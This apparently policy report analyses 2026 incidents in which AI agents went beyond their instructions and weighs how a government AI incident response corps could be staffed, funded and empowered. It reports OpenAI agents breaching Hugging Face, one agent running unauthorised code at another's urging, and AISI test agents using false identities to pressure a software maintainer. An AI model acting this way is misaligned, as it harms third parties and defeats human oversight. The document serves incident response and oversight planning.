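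The independent review did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour or assess how the company had investigated it, two of the things a government would most want to know. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee on disaster management, objected that the reviewers could not question the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted important details.

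When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, the safeguards on leading commercial AI models blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The company advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. A public response team would probably face the same problem, and a model of this kind would be a cheap addition to the equipment it prepares in quiet years.

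Most of the public action by US officials came from Congress. Senator Josh Hawley's letter of 9 September contained 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to judge its models, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His request suggests that the agencies did not yet have full access to that information seven weeks after OpenAI's admission.

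The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at the hearing Hawley's subcommittee held on 30 September, including the president of METR and the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Congress was also relying on outside experts. The government's own centre for testing models had lost its director on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the attack.

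### The Medicare portal and other late warnings

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. Parnes (2026), a security company's co-founder, discusses the case in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article about how long victims wait to be told.

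The 84 days include both the time the agent's operator took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell Australia. Separating the two would require the operator's records. If the government first heard of the access on 10 September, its own monitoring had either missed it or not recognised it as the work of an AI agent. A single visit by an agent can look like ordinary traffic, so this may be weak evidence about the skill of Australia's cyber staff.

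The warning came 84 days after the access, and a faster response team would have made little difference to a delay that long. If Australia needed 30 days after the warning to get qualified people working on the case, they would have started on day 114. A standing corps that could start within one day would have begun on day 85. If the warning had instead come after three days, even the slower team would have started on day 33.

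Late warnings were common in 2026. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and testing, and would notify more as its review continued. Some of those notified were governments and public agencies. The US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected, according to press reports cited in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

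OpenAI chose the criteria for these notices, which cover cases where models may have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a third party. The company generally withholds the names of affected organisations when it thinks they need protection, and lets them decide whether to go public. That is reasonable for a hospital or a small business, but a government's central cyber agency may not know how many departments have received a notice unless each one passes it on.

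### The incident inside AISI's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident in July, when its scientists gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), the agents took unauthorised actions against real online projects and people. They took 19 such actions in all, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept the change. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

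AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and reduced some of the companies' safeguards to see the models' full abilities, so the 8% figure does not show how often ordinary AI products misbehave. These choices also made the incident possible, as they had at OpenAI.

AISI published its account on 4 August, at most 34 days after the earliest run. That period covers detection, investigation and writing, so it does not show how quickly staff noticed the actions and stopped the agents. The institute could read the logs of its own tests without an outside warning or a company's permission. By 1 October it had described new layers of network isolation, live monitoring and safer test design.

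The incident reflects badly on how AISI ran the test but well on how it investigated what happened. Its specialists, whose job is to find dangerous behaviour, let agents reach people outside the test, so expertise alone does not contain an agent. The institute published its mistake within weeks, so other testers could learn from it. Because it was investigating itself, outsiders cannot easily check whether its account is complete.

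### The October guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents go beyond their instructions. The White House had called for this work in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The government took about 15 months to go from that recommendation to its first guidance on such incidents.

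The agencies' central term is "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that in a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the measures that keep them under human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys commands that a criminal hid in a web page, the case falls outside the definition, although it may still be a cyber attack.

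The definition fits both the Hugging Face breach and AISI's tests. OpenAI found that one agent in the breach hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so when another agent told it to. This still seems to count as uninstructed, because the other agent was not the operator and presumably not an adversary.

Victims would find the definition harder to use. An agent acting on its own and an agent following a criminal's orders may leave similar traces. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which it was dealing with, so its staff had to assume a human attacker might be behind the agents. The distinction matters in a later investigation of the operator, but a victim cannot use it to decide whom to call on the first day.

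The main audience is organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The agencies advise them to do the following:

- Give agents only the access they need, and prepare ways to shut them down quickly.
- Watch for agents outside their permitted area.
- Preserve the model and its test environment so that investigators can study them.
- Restart agents only after checking that monitoring and shutdown controls work.
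- Tell affected parties, and share details with the public as early as is feasible.

Companies must still meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. But sharing information about the agents themselves with the model-testing centre and the NSA is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company could therefore report a break-in but leave out the information about the agent that would help other developers prevent a similar one.

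Parnes criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. He sells security services, so he has a commercial interest, but his objection is fair. The guidance is written for the organisation whose agent caused the incident, and although it recommends telling victims, it gives them no way to insist on being told. The victim has to recognise an agent's activity in its own logs, then find out whose agent it was and what it took. Hugging Face could do much of this because it is an AI company, but a clinic or a town council probably could not.

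*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes that countries agree on a short standard record for these events. The record would cover the agent's assigned task, what the agent did beyond it, how someone detected and stopped the agent, the effect on others, and the conditions under which testing resumed. Countries could use it without adopting the same AI laws. It would make incidents easier to compare, but someone would still have to send it promptly.

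### Too few experts or too little notice?

One explanation for governments' slow response is that they had too few people who could investigate an AI agent. The other is that companies did not tell governments about the incidents, and governments had no right to the evidence. Each explanation fits some delays better than others.

| Delay | Length | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's first sign of trouble to its tracing the break-in | About eight weeks | Poor communication inside OpenAI |
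| From Hugging Face's public notice to the naming of the attacker | 5 days | The identifying records were at OpenAI |
| From access to the Medicare portal to notice | 84 days | Late detection or late notice by the operator |
| From OpenAI's admission to full technical reports | 36 days | Time needed to investigate; OpenAI's control of the evidence |
| From the EU gaining its powers to its detailed questions | 96 days | Legal procedure, perhaps with too few staff |

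Governments were slow to learn what had happened mostly because companies did not notify them. Cyber agencies can move quickly once notified, as Britain's did after OpenAI briefed it on the PHP flaws.

The lack of a legal right to the evidence is a weaker explanation for what happened after 21 July. METR and Redwood had no legal powers either, yet their researchers spent six days inside OpenAI. A government team could have asked for the same access, and a company under that much public criticism would have found it awkward to refuse. There is no public sign that anyone in the government asked before September. An agency with enough specialists available would have been more likely to ask.

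A government relying on consent, though, might have had to accept terms like those OpenAI set for its reviewers, when it chose the dates they could examine and what to redact. The FBI can ask a court for a warrant if it suspects a crime, but a model-testing agency cannot. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and a lack of such intent would make a criminal case harder to build. Even a legal right may not be enough, since the EU's AI Office had one for about three months before it put its detailed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

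Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need both staff and investigative powers to act on incident reports, and they warn against leaving reports with a state agency that can do little about them. Ordinary cyber responders may also need new methods. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services, and that AI systems may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide to address AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

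AISI and OpenAI both had expert staff and direct access to the evidence, and each took roughly a month to publish a full account. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a public team would not have published much sooner, though it could have warned others in the meantime. OpenAI was still notifying organisations on 25 September, 66 days after it admitted the breach, and a second team reading the same logs might have identified some of those organisations sooner.

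Governments are unlikely to stop an agent during an attack. Sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No government could learn of an incident, decide to act and send people in that time, so containment will have to remain the operator's job. Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit and the reporting rules under discussion in the American Super Intelligence Force could still speed up the response in the days and weeks after an attack.

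## What the cases share, where they differ, and how an AI response corps could be built

If operators have to contain their own AI agents, a public response team would do most of its work in the days and weeks after an attack. Several older corps already work on that timescale. The table compares them with newer bodies that test or supervise AI models. The sizes are the latest published figures, but the times come from single cases or official targets and may not be typical.

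| Case | Employment | Size | Who can send them | Mobilisation time | Peacetime work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | Standing corps on two-year terms | 95 (July 2025) | CDC, after a health authority invites it | Same or next day in the best-known cases | Disease investigation at CDC and health departments | One missed intake halves it |
| US disaster medical teams (NDMS) | Call-up reserve | 3,569 (March 2026) | HHS, after a state asks FEMA for help | Two days from activation to New Orleans in 2005 | Civilian hospital jobs | Members' own hospitals need them in an epidemic |
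| NEST | On-call laboratory staff | Not public; up to 600 for one site in 1996 | NEST Director | Two hours' notice during a 1978 alert | Weapons and radiation work | Almost no real bomb cases to learn from |
| US Tech Force | Full-time staff on terms of up to two years | About 500 (November 2026) | Each agency, for its own recruits | No known call-out procedure | Modernising agencies' systems | Hard to move members between agencies |
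| CISA | Full-time staff | Roughly 2,200 (November 2026) | The agency itself | Public warning about a day after the PHP leak | Protecting federal networks | Lost about a third of its staff |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Private firms on prepaid contracts | €36 million over three years | ENISA, at a government's request | Up to 48 hours to answer a request | Testing organisations' defences | Firms' other customers call at the same time |
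| AISI | Full-time staff | Over 100 technical staff | No published procedure | Unpublished | Testing models | Needs companies' consent |
| CAISSI | Full-time staff | 20 to 30 | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Unpublished | Testing models | Very small, with no permanent director |
| EU AI Office | Contract staff, plus a roster of 60 scientists | About 40 in its safety unit | European Commission | 96 days from gaining its powers to detailed questions on the 2026 incidents | Talks with developers about compliance | Slow procedure, few technical staff |

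### Patterns and exceptions

Most of these experts keep their skills between emergencies through their ordinary jobs, which prepare them much better for the technical part of an emergency than for the organisational part. The disaster medical teams treated patients all year but worked without ventilators in New Orleans. In the 1986 Indianapolis exercise, the weapons scientists knew their subject, but the agencies had not settled their roles after the FBI's assault. An AI corps would probably have the same gap, because testing models would teach its members how agents behave but not how to get a hospital's logs outside working hours.

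The epidemic investigators, the medical teams and the model testers generally wait for an invitation. The EU's AI Office can legally demand answers, but it was slow to do so. In an AI incident, the victim who wants help and the company that holds the evidence are usually different organisations. An AI corps would therefore need both an invitation from the victim and access to the developer's records.

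Former members are a hidden reserve for some of the older corps, above all the epidemic service. The departures of 2025 unintentionally created another, including roughly 1,000 people from CISA who know federal networks. But their clearances may be running out. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that contractors' staff need a new clearance after 24 months without access to classified information. If the same limit applies to former employees, people who left CISA in spring 2025 will reach it in spring 2027.

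Governments founded many of these bodies soon after a scare. DARPA paid for the first computer emergency team within weeks of the 1988 worm, and the Atomic Energy Commission set up the nuclear team six months after the Boston letter. AISI is an exception, because Britain created it before any serious AI incident. The 2026 incidents may offer a similar opportunity to create an AI corps. In the United States they have so far led to a task force, voluntary guidance and several bills, but no announced response team.

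Congress may find it easier to give agencies special authority to hire experts than to pass binding rules on AI. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the Congress elected in November might have large majorities for mandatory incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president, who opposes binding rules, can veto them. Special hiring authority is less controversial. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress routinely adds it to the annual defence bill, often in a sentence or two.

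Nearly all the American bodies have lost staff, leaders or recruits since 2025, and those whose staff serve short terms are especially vulnerable to hiring freezes. NEST is probably better protected because most of its members have other jobs in the weapons programme, so a cut to the emergency budget would not by itself remove them from the payroll. AI responders' jobs would be safer if they also did ordinary work that an agency needed.

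### How large a corps would have to be

Suppose an emergency needs 20 AI experts deployed at a time for 42 days, close to the 46 days between the Hugging Face break-in and the full technical reports. With three shifts, six or seven of them would be working at any hour. If a new group takes over every 14 days, the response needs three groups, or 60 deployments.

If each member deploys once and the deployable share is 0.5, the government needs 120 people (60 ÷ 0.5). With two-year terms, it must recruit 60 people a year. At an assumed $300,000 per person, the annual cost is $36 million. The table shows how these results change with the assumptions.

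| Assumptions | People | Recruits a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable share of 0.5 | 120 | 60 | $36 million |
| Deployable share of 0.3 | 200 | 100 | $60 million |
| Share of 0.5; the first group rests, then returns as the third | 80 | 40 | $24 million |
| Share of 0.5; $350,000 a head | 120 | 60 | $42 million |

The deployable share matters most. If a government built a corps of 120 and found during an emergency that only 30% could deploy, it could send 36 people, enough to fill 20 places for about 25 days. Most of FEMA's cadres were below 30% when Hurricane Maria arrived.

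The cost per head may also be too low. IFP uses $350,000 but assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would add 12 to 20 people to a corps of 120. On the other hand, 20 experts may be more than a single incident needs. METR and Redwood sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, although they answered much narrower questions than a government would ask.

A reserve would cost far less. If each reservist spent ten days a year on exercises and another 14 on deployment in a year with an emergency, that emergency year would take 24 of about 260 paid days, or roughly $28,000 each at the same rate. But a reserve drawn from AI companies and universities would probably have a low deployable share, because its members' employers would need them during the same emergency.

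A mixed design avoids much of this problem. A full-time core of 40, half of them deployable, could supply the first group of 20. Reservists would fill the second and third groups, which would give them two to four weeks to arrange their release. If 30% of reservists were deployable, filling those 40 places would take 133 reservists. The core would cost $12 million a year and the reservists about $3.7 million in a year with one such emergency, plus the cost of an administrative office. This is less than half the cost of the full-time corps. FEMA already divides the work this way.

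### Choices a government would have to make

The corps would have to read logs to work out what an agent did, in what order, and whether it is still active. It would have to reproduce the agent's behaviour by running the same model under the same conditions, to find out whether other copies might do the same. It would also have to advise ministers.

Reproducing a behaviour can take many attempts. In AISI's July tests, agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of runs. At that rate, an investigator would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (0.92^36 is about 0.05). Behaviour that appears in 1% of runs would require about 300. The team would therefore need the model, a copy of its working environment and enough computing power for hundreds of runs.

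A response corps would need direct access to senior officials, because its advice is useful only if someone with authority listens. According to Transformer, the American testing centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government's export controls took the model offline in 2026, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The Institute for Progress wants the centre to be able to advise senior officials directly.

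The Institute for Law & AI sorts the relevant skills into eight groups and lists which of them would be needed in each of seven imagined crises, such as a foreign state hiding a backdoor in the AI system that defends the power grid. People who evaluate and attack models appear in all seven lists. Researchers who study how to understand and control models appear in six, and specialists in protecting AI applications from abuse appear in none. A government could therefore build the corps around the kind of evaluators that AISI and CAISSI already employ.

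People who know both AI and another field, such as cybersecurity or biology, are much rarer. Officials told the institute that a crisis is usually over before specialists from different fields can develop a common technical language. A corps would have to pair AI specialists with specialists in other fields before a crisis begins.

Each of the main legal routes for bringing outside experts into the US government has limits. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and non-profits can lend staff and share the cost, but companies cannot. Agencies can appoint experts from any sector as consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, which Tech Force uses, does not let the government share the cost with the expert's employer. Even these faster routes usually take three to six months.

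Citizenship is another limit, because most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad and non-citizens cannot get a security clearance. Non-citizens could still help with incidents that involve no classified information. Published accounts of the METR and Redwood review mention no classified material. The corps could have one team with clearances and one without, as long as someone on the cleared team could explain the necessary facts to the other.

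**Pay.** The government would have to pay the full-time core well by government standards, perhaps with an allowance like AISI's. It could ask employers to make up the difference between government pay and reservists' usual salaries. The ban on outside pay for government work exempts "special government employees", who serve no more than 130 days a year, so a reservist serving 24 days would qualify.

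A Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000, so clearing a corps of 120 would cost a little over $600,000, less than 2% of its yearly budget. The delay is a bigger problem than the expense. A clearance that includes access to the most sensitive intelligence often takes close to a year or longer. A recruit who applied on the first day of a two-year term could spend half of it without full access, so the process should start as soon as the government makes an offer. The institute also recommends consistent rules on past drug use. Some agencies now tolerate almost none, while others overlook use from several years ago.

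**Access to models and evidence.** The government and each major developer should agree in advance whom to call, which logs to save, how long to keep a copy of the model, and where investigators may run it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and would give the agency the right to information for its investigation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would allow 72 hours, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. Notice after 72 hours would come too late to help a victim during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days, but it would still come much sooner than the 84 days Australia waited.

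Investigators should probably run a company's model on the company's own computers where they can, because a government copy would be a target for foreign spies. If the company is unwilling or its systems are compromised, the government needs secure computers of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a cluster for testing models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. That is few by industry standards, but the security would be difficult and slow to build, according to the memo.

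Staff already working inside the companies would be quicker still. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners there, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. They would know the companies' systems before anything went wrong, but they might be slow to notice faults they had grown used to.

**Exercises.** The institute suggests exercises about twice a year, perhaps alongside major AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway. Two three-day exercises for 120 people would take 720 days of staff time, or about $830,000 at the assumed rate. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises with companies and non-profits, and a process for learning from each incident. As with NEST, some exercises should be unannounced and test whether the duty officer recognises a serious report.

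**Who activates the corps.** One named official, with deputies, should be able to send a first team without asking a committee. The host agency matters too, and the institute compares four:

- The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and a new president could drop the programme.
- The Energy Department has scientists and large computers.
- The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers, but researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it.
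- NIST houses the testing centre, which is already overstretched.

The Energy Department is a stronger candidate than the comparison suggests. The institute objects that emergency response is not the department's main mission, but the department has run NEST for about half a century, so it has duty officers, travel arrangements and rules for releasing laboratory staff. It would still have to learn to work with AI companies.

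The threshold for sending experts should be much lower than the threshold for ordering a company to shut down a model. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that governors should need objective, verifiable findings to invoke emergency powers over AI, and that the law should limit the scope and duration of those powers. It cites Pennsylvania, whose voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. These limits are sensible for coercion, but a corps that could work only during a declared emergency would need an extension halfway through a 42-day investigation. Experts who come by invitation and give advice don't need emergency powers, so a victim's report should be enough to send them.

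**Conflicts of interest.** The rules for special government employees are somewhat looser than those for ordinary staff, but a reservist with shares in the company under investigation would still have to stay off the case. The sizing formula therefore needs another fraction, the share of reservists without conflicts. If a quarter had to stay off a case, the mixed design would need about 178 reservists instead of 133 (133 ÷ 0.75). For each major developer, the corps should keep a list of members who could investigate it.

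Conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally do not cover contractors' staff. An agency could hire the same engineer through a contractor and avoid the paperwork, but the engineer would still have the conflict. The institute points out that a company whose model caused a crisis would gain from joining the response, which could limit the damage to its reputation. Its engineers should explain their system to the investigators, but other people should write the findings.

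### Proposals so far

The Institute for Law & AI's National AI Reserve Corps is the proposal closest to a dedicated body. Its members would have clearances, joint training and job protection like that of military reservists. The proposal does not set a size or budget. The study's six recommendations all concern personnel, so they would give reservists no new right to see a company's logs.

The Federation of American Scientists published a plan to expand the American testing centre to 80–150 technical staff, at $67–155 million a year after a setup cost of $155–275 million. The centre would have a directorate for emergency response, and its director could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council and send warnings to the president. But the plan's staff breakdown covers only research, security testing, policy and support, with no staff dedicated to emergencies. The plan leaves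 possible legal powers to a later study and projects that reaching full capacity would take more than 18 months.

*Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), by the federal AI advisory committee NAIAC, recommends using an existing federally funded research centre, which would be a faster way to start. DARPA did this for the first computer emergency team, which had basic capabilities within several months. Such a centre can recruit and pay staff more flexibly than an agency can. But the staff would be contractors, so government officials would have to make the decisions and know enough to judge the contractors' advice.

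Others have concentrated on plans and legal powers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency protocols. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous system, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The department would act through CISA and could check compliance with audits and inspections. CISA would need experts who can tell, for example, whether a system is hiding its abilities, but it is short of staff. The bill might also miss the models behind incidents like the Hugging Face breach, because it applies to companies that offer the system to outside users, and an internal model did most of that attack.

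The Future Society's *AI security policy* sums up the problem with relying on disclosure laws as "reporting is not response". Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit is the only response body here with a budget. If its £40 million pays for about 65 people and half of them can deploy, it could fill 20 posts for about 23 days. Britain has not yet announced the unit's host, staff or powers.

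### Four objections

AI skills can go out of date within months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about 28-fold in two years (2^(24/5)). A former member who had not kept up would be a poor reservist, so alumni would be less useful to an AI corps than to the epidemic service. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses the same problem to argue for a reserve, whose members stay current through their ordinary jobs. Full-time staff could stay current by testing each new model. LawAI's suggestion for Tech Force, to send some government employees to companies for a year or two, would also suit a response corps. Other skills last longer, such as preserving evidence and knowing whom to call in each ministry. Still, the speed at which AI skills go out of date is a good reason not to pay experts just to wait for an emergency.

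Companies can outbid the state, and most of their researchers won't take a pay cut to work for a government. But a corps of 120 people serving two years each would need only 60 recruits a year. NobleReach, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first cohort, then 1,300 and 3,000 in the next two, according to MeriTalk. Many of these applicants may lack the skills an AI corps needs, but senior people sometimes join government too. In July 2026 the American testing centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Keeping such people is harder. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps hired about 50 people in 2024 and lost a number of them within a year or so. A government can plan for people to leave after two years if it keeps recruiting.

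The case for contractors and non-profit evaluators is stronger. METR and Redwood produced the best outside account of the Hugging Face breach without government involvement. The government could keep such groups on retainer and pay them only for the hours they work, as FEMA does for some supplies and services through contracts it signs before a disaster. This is cheaper than a corps and avoids many hiring rules. But OpenAI set the limits of METR and Redwood's review, and a contractor would need the government's backing to go beyond such limits. Contractors are also not allowed to direct federal employees, and agencies need enough in-house expertise to check their work. I think contractors could replace most of the reserve, including much of the log analysis, but the government should employ the core staff who decide what to investigate and what to tell ministers.

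AI tools may also replace much of the staff. Hugging Face used a model to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. If tools halved the number of experts needed at once, from 20 to 10, the full-time corps would shrink from 120 people to 60 and cost $18 million a year. But the same progress could increase the number of incidents, and if two happened at once, the government would need all 120 people. Investigators would also have to check that their tools were reliable, especially if the company under investigation had supplied them. A government could reasonably start with the smaller corps and expand it if incidents became more frequent, as long as the clearances and access agreements were already in place.
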